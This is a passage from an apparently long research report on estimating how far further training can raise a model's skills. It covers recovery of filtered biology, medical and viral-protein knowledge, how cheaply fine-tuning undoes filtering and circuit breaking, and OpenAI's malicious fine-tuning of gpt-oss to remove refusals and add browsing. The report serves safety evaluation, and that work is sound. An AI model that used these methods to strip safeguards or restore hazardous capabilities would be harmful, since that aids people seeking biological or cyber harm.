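Some of the improvement could still come from learning how to answer test questions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, reduces this problem by briefly fine-tuning each version of the model on the same examples before testing it. Over mid-training, the score rose from 35.8% to 74.1% on a mathematics test and from 43.3% to 73.8% on a programming test. The final version went through the fine-tuning examples three times instead of twice, which may account for a little of the rise. Most of it seems to come from skill that the earlier version did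 not have, or at least that brief fine-tuning could not bring out.

Gains from data added late in training can also fade. After mid-training, the Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 models on longer documents. The smaller model's mathematics score then fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, and the larger model's fell from 69.7% to 61.4%, even though two-thirds of the text in this stage came from the mid-training mixture. A test of the finished model can therefore miss skill that the model had a few weeks earlier. Restoring that skill would presumably take less data than teaching it from scratch.

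### Rare programming languages

Little-used programming languages are a better stand-in for scarce subjects, because text about them is hard to find and a computer can check the answers. *Agnostics* (2025) notes that the largest public collection of code has about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes of Julia and Fortran, two languages common in scientific computing. Gleam and MoonBit have far less.

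Skill doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of text available. Giagnorio and colleagues found that models solved nearly 100% of the problems in some tests of widely used programming languages. They usually solved more than half in languages with a modest amount of public code, and fewer than 20% in Gleam and MoonBit. Popularity did not fully determine the ranking even among the better-known languages, so the amount of text was not the only influence.

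With further training, scores on the hard Gleam and MoonBit problems rose from near zero to between 15% and 25%. Scores for Pharo, another little-used language, started much higher. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter coding model scored 71.5% on completing partly written Pharo methods before any Pharo training, and 83.7% after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Across five models, the same training reduced syntax errors by an average of 33%.

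The model gained fewer points in Pharo than in Gleam, but training removed a larger share of its errors in Pharo, 43% compared with 15% to 25%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, since a partly written method already gives the model some information about the language. Still, an evaluator could not have predicted either gain from the starting score. In Gleam, a starting score near zero left room for a large improvement, but training on the available text achieved only part of it.

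The supply of text does not always limit how far a skill can grow. *Agnostics* describes a method that restates programming tasks so that they apply to any language, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on them. The method does not need a good collection of examples in a rare language, but it does need an easy way to check each attempt, which is available in programming but not in much of laboratory science.

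### Adding the data from the start

All these gains came from data that developers added late. The alternative is specialized pretraining, which uses the data from the start.

Researchers tested it with three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, the equivalent of a few thousand books. The first was mostly folk tunes in a text-based musical notation, plus general writing about music. The second contained chemistry teaching material, and the third contained formal mathematical proofs. The researchers pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with the specialist dataset making up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total. At 5%, the dataset was repeated about 33 times.

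They then fine-tuned every model on the specialist dataset, trying several learning rates and letting each model repeat the data for as long as its loss on unseen text kept falling. This gave the model without early exposure a fair chance to catch up.

It did not catch up on any of the three subjects. The table shows the best result with early exposure against the result without early exposure.

| Dataset | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
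|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, and the other columns make them look larger than they are. Loss falls slowly by this point in training, so even a small reduction normally takes many more tokens. With music in the mixture, for example, the model needed about 114 billion tokens to match the loss that the ordinary model reached with 200 billion.

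The last column gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained only on general text and then fine-tuned. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat it. On chemistry, early exposure closed less than a quarter of the performance gap between the two model sizes.

Making specialist data 2% of the mixture also raised test scores after fine-tuning, by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics and up to 4 points on music theory. The gain varied with the length of pretraining, and in a few cases there was none.

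Early exposure seems to help most when a subject is unlike the rest of the training text. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, which varied how much ordinary Japanese text the models saw in pretraining. Including translated sentence pairs from the start reduced loss by about 2% when ordinary Japanese made up 10% of the general text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Removing still more Japanese made little further difference.

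Predicting which real subjects are unlike web text is harder. The researchers tried five statistical measures of similarity, which all predicted the results of the Japanese experiment well, but none of the five ranked music, proofs and chemistry correctly. One, which trains a classifier to tell two collections apart, gave almost exactly the reverse order. Only the ordinary model's loss after fine-tuning ranked the three correctly, and three subjects are too few to trust that result much. Still, a high loss after fine-tuning may be a useful warning that the same data would have helped more in pretraining.

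### Why early exposure reduces overfitting

During fine-tuning, every token comes from the specialist dataset, so the model soon overfits. In these experiments, the loss on unseen specialist text began to rise after about five passes through the dataset. In pretraining, the general text mixed in with the specialist data slows overfitting, as the English text did in the German experiments.

A model with early exposure also begins fine-tuning with a lower loss on the subject, so it has less left to learn and fine-tuning can stop before overfitting becomes serious. At the same training loss, the model that had already seen the music dataset 33 times did better on unseen music than the one trained on it for the first time. It also forgot less of its general knowledge.

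The researchers describe the loss on unseen specialist text as the sum of two parts,

L(T) = (A T^(−a) + C) + G T^g,

where T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the loss on the specialist training text, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text, which keeps growing as the model memorises. The total is lowest when the two rates of change cancel, at

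T = (a A / (g G))^(1/(a + g)).

A larger specialist share makes the training loss fall faster but also the gap grow faster, so the lowest point comes sooner. After fitting the constants to shares of up to 5%, the researchers correctly predicted that a 10% share of music would start to do harm at around 70 billion tokens. That is about 23 passes through the dataset, a little above the limit of 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found for German.

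Overfitting may not be the only reason that timing matters. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns a feature of its data only if the feature is prominent enough. Suppose a specialist feature has strength β in the specialist text and does not occur in general text. If specialist text makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's strength in the whole mixture is αβ, and the model learns it when

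αβ > τ,

where τ is the threshold for learning. Without early exposure, α is zero and the model never learns the feature in pretraining, however long it trains. With β at 50 and τ at 0.4, to take invented numbers, a share of 1% is enough and a share of 0.5% is not. A small share can therefore make a large difference if the subject has strong patterns of its own. The result resembles the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies, though real models are much more complicated than the one in the proof.

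Evaluators can reduce overfitting during fine-tuning by mixing general text back in, a practice known as *replay*. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, replay improved accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. In the music experiments, making general text 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data slowed overfitting. But models with early exposure still reached a lower loss, even when fine-tuned without replay.

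### When there is very little text

Specialized pretraining is less reliable for very small datasets, and datasets on a narrow hazardous subject may usually be that small. The researchers repeated the music experiment with datasets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure helped at every dataset size, most of all at 30 million tokens. After 120 billion or more, the benefit shrank for both smaller datasets, and early exposure sometimes made results worse.

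Adding the data later worked better for the 30-million-token dataset. The researchers took an ordinary model after 180 billion tokens and trained it for another 20 billion with music at 1% of the mixture. After fine-tuning, this model beat the ones trained on music from the beginning. The researchers had also tried a 0.1% share over the whole run, which works out to about seven passes through the dataset, the same as the late stage. The later timing itself therefore seems to have helped, perhaps because the model already had the general skills it needed to use the music.

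With 3 million tokens of music, the model overfitted even when the music came late. But at the smallest share the researchers tried, the model still went through the music 67 times, whether they spread it over the whole run or saved it for the end. Their results therefore don't establish that 3 million tokens are useless in pretraining. A smaller share would have reduced the repetition, although at 0.01% of the mixture the model might not have learned the material at all.

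The best time to add the data within the late stage is also uncertain. Developers often add special data at the very end, when the learning rate is close to zero, but some experiments have found it more effective to add it before the learning rate drops.

### What a fine-tuning test can miss

An evaluator who fine-tunes a finished model on a specialist dataset measures how much that data adds late in training. In all three subjects, the same data added more when it was also included in pretraining, so a fine-tuning test can understate how much someone could increase the skill by training a model on the data from the beginning.

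How much the timing matters depends on who is training the model. Someone who has only downloaded a model cannot change its pretraining, so fine-tuning is the relevant test for them. The developer and any well-funded laboratory that trains its own models can change the pretraining mixture for their next model. Their headroom includes the gain from early exposure, so a fine-tuning result is a lower bound on what they could reach.

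Continued pretraining lies between these cases. Anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model on general text mixed with a small share of specialist data, as the researchers did with the 30-million-token music dataset, and then fine-tune it. An evaluator who only fine-tunes the model will miss any skill that continued pretraining would have added.

In the experiments so far, adding the data late has missed a few points of gain, which is small compared with the 20 to 36 points that late upsampling added in mathematics, although those models were larger and had far more data to draw on. Someone who starts late thus seems able to get most of the available gain. The gap could be wider for frontier models. Among music models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the advantage of early exposure grew with model size. The researchers attribute this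 to larger models memorising a small dataset more easily during fine-tuning.

### Gains that stay close to the training data

A higher score after extra training may reflect improvement only on problems like those in the new data, which evaluators call an *in-domain* gain, or improvement across the subject, which they call an *out-of-domain* gain. Much of Olmo 3's new mathematics data was designed with particular tests in mind. For one dataset, the Allen Institute generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 practice problems that accompany a well-known mathematics test. Training on an equal mix of the generated problems and web text raised the score on that test by 13 points and on a different test of school mathematics by 14, so the benefit spread at least to other mathematics problems.

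The institute also set some tests aside until after release. On the mathematics test among them, the finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.7%, 7.5 points above its predecessor's 16.2%. On the tests used during development, it scored 54.7%, 13 points above its predecessor's 41.7%. The tests differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much of the improvement carries over to unseen tests.

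Leaked test questions can exaggerate a gain further. The institute found complete sets of test questions in some public training datasets and removed them before the final run. Compared with a model trained on the cleaned data, one trained on the uncleaned data scored noticeably higher on several tests, about the same on others, and lower on school mathematics.

Biology is a harder case, because a new problem may involve a mechanism absent from the training data. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to answer questions about DNA, gene activity and proteins. Each combined a small language model with another model trained on biological data. The in-domain tests used new examples from groups in the fine-tuning data, and the out-of-domain tests used disease pathways, a disease and species absent from that data.

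More fine-tuning on the same examples kept raising in-domain scores well after out-of-domain scores had begun to fall. On the DNA task, the in-domain score of the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 68% after one pass to about 90% after 16. Its out-of-domain score peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. In the experiments on gene activity, the out-of-domain score fell by about 18 points from its peak.

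Adding new examples was safer than making further passes over the same ones. On the protein task, Fesser and colleagues used five times as many examples in a single pass. Both in-domain and out-of-domain scores rose, then levelled off after about half the data. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost performance, adding about 5 points out-of-domain on the DNA task. Continued pretraining on general biology text improved most results, with the largest gains out-of-domain. That text wasn't specific to any of the tasks, so it may have helped in the same way as the related subjects in the data-mixing experiments.

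The models were small (the Qwen versions had at most about 4 billion parameters), and the researchers graded only final answers, so a correct answer could have come from a shortcut instead of sound biological reasoning. Even so, the choice of test can change an estimate of headroom considerably. An evaluator who tuned the DNA model for the highest in-domain score would train it for about 16 passes and report a gain of 22 points over a single pass. By then, its performance on unfamiliar pathways would already have fallen from its peak.

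## How much fine-tuning does it take to restore a skill that was filtered out?

Fine-tuning can restore most of what a filter removed for less than $100 of computing, if someone already has suitable text. The number of tokens needed ranges from about 0.1 million to more than a billion, largely because researchers have used different tests and targets. When a developer has made the data scarce on purpose, these experiments are the most direct measure of headroom. But they aim only to match the unfiltered model, so they are weaker evidence about growth beyond that level.

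*Recovery cost* is the tokens, compute or money needed to fine-tune a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level. An ablation shows that the filtered model's headroom is at least the gap between the two models' scores, but only for an actor who has the resources to repeat the pretraining. A recovery experiment can show that a far smaller budget is enough to close that gap.

### Relearning filtered biology

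*Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a mid-training stage with extra scientific text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in mid-training. A milder filter used a classifier to let some flagged documents back into mid-training. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

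The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, the proxy benchmark for biology, after fixing flaws in it. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models could all answer 32% of the questions without seeing the question text. The researchers dropped those questions, which left 868. In a second version, a kind of completion test, the model never sees the four options together. Instead, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability after the question.

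| Model | Multiple choice | Completion test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing earns 25% on all three tests. Filtering therefore lowered the models' scores most of the way to the guessing level on the completion test and about halfway on multiple choice. Training on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the more mildly filtered one by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

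The unfiltered model was also weak. Its training stopped once it reached 50% on the original test, so "recovery" here means closing a gap of about ten points to reach a modest level.

They then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of proxy biology text, closely matched to the test. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a subject. The filtered models evidently lacked the knowledge, whereas the model with circuit breaking still had it and needed only a little fine-tuning to use it again.

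### How close did the filtered models come to the baseline?

Published accounts of this experiment conflict. In a companion article to *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers wrote that after 300 million tokens the filtered models were "still noticeably worse" than the baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 305 million tokens recovered the lost performance in the same experiment. EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the study, released one of the fine-tuned models and describes it in *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. That model's multiple-choice score rose from 34.6% to 43.4% after 6,500 steps, or roughly 200 million tokens, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model.

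The accounts can be reconciled because they summarize different things. The original study averaged four fine-tuning runs, two of which adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while EleutherAI reports the best point in a single run that adjusted all the model's parameters. At that point, the fine-tuned model led the unfiltered model by four questions out of 868, which is well within chance variation, so it is better described as level with the baseline than ahead of it.

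According to the companion article, the fine-tuning improved every model's score, apparently including the unfiltered model's. If so, a filtered model could match the unfiltered model's original score and still score lower than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

On multiple choice, at least one strongly filtered model caught up with the original baseline about two-thirds of the way through the run, but the filtered models stayed behind on average. There is no equally precise figure for the completion test, where the filter had lowered performance more.

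A recovered multiple-choice score may also overstate how much knowledge the model recovered. In one experiment, the researchers altered the models' internal activations without teaching them any biology, and multiple-choice scores rose a surprising amount while completion scores did not. In another, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make the models' ignorance last longer, but their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. The same effect could explain some of the nine points regained in the 6,500-step run, though the study doesn't show how many.

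### What the money covers

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end processor, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Allowing some margin, they estimate that reversing the filter costs less than $100. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours, so fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the processor time.

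That estimate assumes an actor who already has the text and knows how to fine-tune a model. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the text will be the bottleneck, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Li and colleagues spent $200,000 on WMDP, and the paper infers from this that good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. The comparison is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for thousands of test questions, which an actor would not need, while hazardous material could be much harder to assemble than a proxy. The paper acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

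An estimate of headroom that states the budget only in processor-hours therefore leaves out what may be the largest cost.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

An actor can also skip the training and give the model a relevant document along with the question. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it.

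Circuit breaking helped filtered models resist answering from the abstract, because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject even when the prompt contains the answer. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

Text in the prompt can therefore partly substitute for training data, at least for questions that a single passage answers. The experiment always supplied exactly the right passage, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory around it, so the task was essentially reading comprehension. A model with no training on beekeeping could likewise find the recommended hive temperature in a manual. But working out why a particular colony is failing may require connecting many cases scattered across different pages, and the experiment did not test that.

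A high open-book score also doesn't mean that the model adds much to what a person could do alone, because, as the researchers point out, someone who can search for the right document can usually read it too.

The rule of giving both models the same tools also applies to documents. It is useful to test the models both with documents and without them (closed-book). Only the difference in closed-book scores measures what the training data contributed, because models with documents may score almost equally even if one knows more. But closed-book scores alone would underestimate what someone with a good library could already do with the filtered model.

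### Does recovery cost more for larger models?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded proteins from viruses. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore performance on viral proteins.

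The filter's effect grew with model size, as it did in the medical experiments. One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations correlates with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without the filter.

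Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the cost of matching the unfiltered model's loss, for the strictest filter and the broadest group of test proteins. One exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations, and all costs use the researchers' price of $4 per processor-hour.

| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
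| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The compute needed to restore the skill rose about fiftyfold from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. Most of that increase comes from model size, since each token takes about twenty times as much compute in the larger model. The rest comes from needing more tokens, because filtering had left larger models further behind, although they learned faster at each step. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models, with larger models needing a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, so it is unclear which trend holds for a large general-purpose model.

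On a different test, the same 3-billion-parameter model needed only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning, or about $16 to $23, to match the unfiltered model's ranking of mutations.

The recovery seems to have been more than superficial. After the largest models were trained further on laboratory measurements, the recovered model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins, while a filtered model that had skipped the recovery step finished 0.063 behind. At 650 million parameters, recovery closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins but raised the loss on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026.

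The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they stopped training well short of the usual length for models of this type. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so restoring the skill in a fully trained model might take more fine-tuning. Their estimates also leave out the work of finding the data. That is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but may not be for other subjects.

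*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports that fine-tuning a genome model with little compute restored some filtered abilities, but that the model's predictive performance stayed modest and unreliable.

### Making recovery harder

A developer might increase the fine-tuning needed to restore a skill by training the model to do worse on the subject, as well as filtering it out. Glarou and Jaggi tried this with medicine, using a method they call DETER. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed pages for one step meant to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

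They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on unseen papers matched that of a model trained without any filter. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
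| Filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

*Unlearning*, a short extra stage of training meant to erase a subject from a finished model, added little to the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the skill. Suppressing the subject during pretraining raised that amount twentyfold in the largest model, and the advantage grew with model size. General loss rose by only 0.01, although the model also became worse at biology.

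In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little. It is 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model, or about a shelf of books. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this and conclude only that suppression increases the fine-tuning needed under the attacks they tried. They used one pretraining run per configuration and changed the suppression strength for the largest model, so the exact trend with model size is uncertain.

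Reaching the target loss on papers did not undo all the effects of suppression. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models were still behind the document-filtered ones when fine-tuning ended, long after both had reached that target. An actor who wanted correct answers might therefore need more fine-tuning than the table suggests.

### Why the token counts differ so much

Set side by side, the recovery costs hardly seem to measure the same thing.

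| Experiment | Pretraining tokens | What had to match the unfiltered model | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering, 1 billion parameters | About 21 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression, 1 billion parameters | About 21 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
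| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | 3.7 billion | Loss on biology articles in Wikipedia | 85–92 million | 2.3–2.5% |
| EleutherAI, 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | Multiple-choice biology score | About 200 million | 0.04% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 315 billion | Loss on viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. The smallest model in the table needed hundreds of times as many tokens as the billion-parameter medical model, even though both experiments measured loss.

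That difference more likely comes from what each study counted as catching up than from the breadth of the subject, since medicine and biology are both very broad. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of Wikipedia article that the filter had removed. The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of such articles, so it had learned both their contents and their style. To catch up, a filtered model needed 62% to 67% as many biology tokens as the unfiltered model had seen, which is close to what we would expect if fine-tuning had to teach the subject again.

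The unfiltered model was much easier to match in the medical experiment. It had learned medicine from web pages, but the test used research papers, which are written differently. Fine-tuning on papers teaches a filtered model their vocabulary, layout and phrasing, which the unfiltered model had less chance to learn. A filtered model can therefore match the unfiltered model's loss while knowing much less medicine. That must have happened here, since 0.1 million tokens is about the length of one book, and the pages missing from the largest model's training would have come to about 4 billion tokens.

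The choice of bar also affects how unlearning compares with filtering. Shilov and colleagues applied unlearning to an unfiltered model, which regained its knowledge of biology after 13 million tokens, compared with 85 million or more for the filtered models. A model trained with their masking method, which confines biology to a removable part of the model, took 92 million, the same as the strict filter. This roughly sevenfold gap is between models whose knowledge of biology was hidden and models that never learned it. It would be hard to see with a bar as low as the one in the medical experiment.

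A beekeeping example shows how strongly the bar affects the cost. Suppose a filtered model's loss on beekeeping falls during fine-tuning as

L(t) = 2.0 + 0.8 (1 + t/0.1)^(−0.3),

where t is millions of tokens and the constants are invented. The loss starts at 2.8, and solving for t gives the tokens needed to reach any chosen level L*:

t = 0.1 [(0.8 / (L* − 2.0))^(1/0.3) − 1].

| Loss that counts as recovery | Tokens needed |
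|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.16 million |
| 2.3 | 2.5 million |
| 2.1 | 102 million |

These figures all come from one model, one dataset and one learning curve. Lowering the recovery threshold from 2.6 to 2.1 increases the fine-tuning required more than six-hundredfold, a difference about as large as the one between the medical and Wikipedia experiments.

Loss and question answering also measure different things. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a technical paper are ordinary words that a model can learn to predict from any similar paper. A test question usually depends on a particular fact, which may appear in only a few documents. A model trained on a hundred beekeeping articles could become good at predicting such articles and still fail a question about which mite treatment is safe in winter, because none of the hundred mentioned it. This is probably part of why recovery in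 the 6.9-billion-parameter model took so many more tokens than recovery in medicine, and why exam performance lagged behind in the suppressed medical models.

Narrow subjects do seem to take less compute to restore than broad ones when the test and the model stay the same, because they contain less to relearn. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, recovery took at most 0.6 exaFLOPs for some groups of viral proteins and more than 4 for the largest and most miscellaneous group. This is discouraging for filters aimed at narrow hazards, although some of the variation may come from differences in how well the unfiltered model predicted each group.

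The number of fine-tuning tokens needed to restore a skill is hard to interpret without knowing the test and the target score. A full curve of score against tokens would be more useful than the single token count at which the model reaches the target, because readers could apply their own target. Ideally, the plot would also show the unfiltered model's scores under the same fine-tuning.

### Growth beyond the unfiltered level

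Cheap recovery is strong evidence that a filtered model's current score is a poor estimate of the upper limit of its skill. If $100 of computing and the right text can bring the model up to the unfiltered model's level, an actor with both can raise its score by at least the full gap between the two models. A developer whose safety case relies on the filtered score would have to show that likely actors lack the text.

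A recovery experiment is much weaker evidence about how far the skill could grow beyond the unfiltered model's level. That level depends on how much relevant text the original training data happened to contain, so it is not a natural limit. With different original data, the same fine-tuning would count as a partial recovery or as an improvement on the baseline. The unfiltered biology model scored only 43%, so the test left plenty of room for higher scores.

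The amount of text needed to restore a skill is a poor guide to the amount needed to improve it further. On the beekeeping curve, lowering the loss from 2.8 to 2.1 takes 102 million tokens, and lowering it by another 0.05 takes about 930 million more. Restoring a skill can take little text because the model has already learned much of the groundwork from related subjects and can pick up the easy part of the subject quickly. Learning the rare facts and methods that come afterwards would take more text, and perhaps text that doesn't exist.

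The one run with precise figures is consistent with such a slowdown. EleutherAI's highest score was 43.4%, after 6,500 steps, and the remaining third of the fine-tuning did not improve it. By then the model was on its second pass through the same text. The plateau could be due to a shortage of new material, the limits of a small model or the limits of the method, and each would imply a different amount of room for improvement with better data.

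There are also signs that unfiltered models can improve with fine-tuning. The companion article to *Deep Ignorance* mentions improvement in every model but gives no figure for the unfiltered one. The protein experiments show the effect more clearly. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training raised the unfiltered model's correlation from about 0.26 to 0.305, so the filtered model was still 0.091 behind when both had been fine-tuned.

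Stopping at the original baseline would have missed the unfiltered model's gain. To measure how far the skill would grow beyond that baseline, an evaluator would also need to fine-tune the unfiltered model on relevant text it had not seen, until its score stopped rising.

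## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for hazardous skills?

OpenAI found that fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss raised several of the model's biology scores but hardly changed its hacking scores. Neither skill reached the level OpenAI treats as high risk, and the company released the model in August 2025. The experiment is the main public attempt by a leading lab to measure, before release, how much more dangerous other people could make a model. Most of the biology gain came from ending the model's refusals and letting it browse the web, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much training on more biology text would have helped.

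### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI uses a method it calls *malicious fine-tuning*, in which the developer takes the attacker's role, trains its own model to be as harmful as possible, and tests the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, a way to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. These assumptions specify the attacker, data and budget needed to estimate headroom.

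OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active on each token. It did not continue the model's pretraining, but it continued the reinforcement learning with the software it uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have software as good, so this was a demanding test of what more reinforcement learning could add.

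OpenAI's choice of method limited the test more than the budget did. The assumed attacker, with one million dollars, could have afforded a good deal of continued pretraining, provided they had suitable text. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss took 2.1 million processor-hours. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues used, one million dollars would buy 250,000 hours, or about 12% of that total. Olmo 3's mid-training, which raised mathematics scores sharply, took a smaller fraction than that.

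OpenAI examined biology and cybersecurity. It left out its third risk category, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold for that category and a little more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to close the gap. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's *High* threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but didn't fine-tune them or give them the same tools. The comparison with these models therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with them, and probably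 exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

### Biology: fewer refusals and better browsing

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability. OpenAI then trained it to search the web while reasoning and trained it on biology tasks, with extra examples for its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result is closer to an upper estimate of what a novice could achieve than a typical one.

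| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus) | Below the consensus, level with o3 |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

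In the study, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge. In OpenAI's model card, which reports tests of the release version, o3 scored higher, so the two are best treated as equal. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The largest improvement was on the long written answers, a test the released model had always refused. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement across the biology tests to browsing and to the model no longer refusing, so the biology practice would explain a fairly small part of it. After targeted practice at finding mistakes, the model still did worse than the experts. Asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer didn't help.

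A small remainder is expected from this design, because reinforcement learning gave the model mainly practice rather than new text. Browsing may also have made up for gaps in what gpt-oss knew, as the abstracts did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. If so, its scores would be weak evidence of how much it could still learn from biology text.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from any method

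OpenAI trained a second version of gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, in which players look for a hidden string by exploiting deliberate flaws in a program. It kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model's score on those puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed 3 points below o3's.

OpenAI also built five small simulated networks for models to attack in a sequence of steps. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided. OpenAI's study implies that models had some success when given hints, but its model card reports none.

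The changes that had worked in biology helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and it found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time.

OpenAI tried several other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None raised the score by more than four points. It also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, with the formula

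P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

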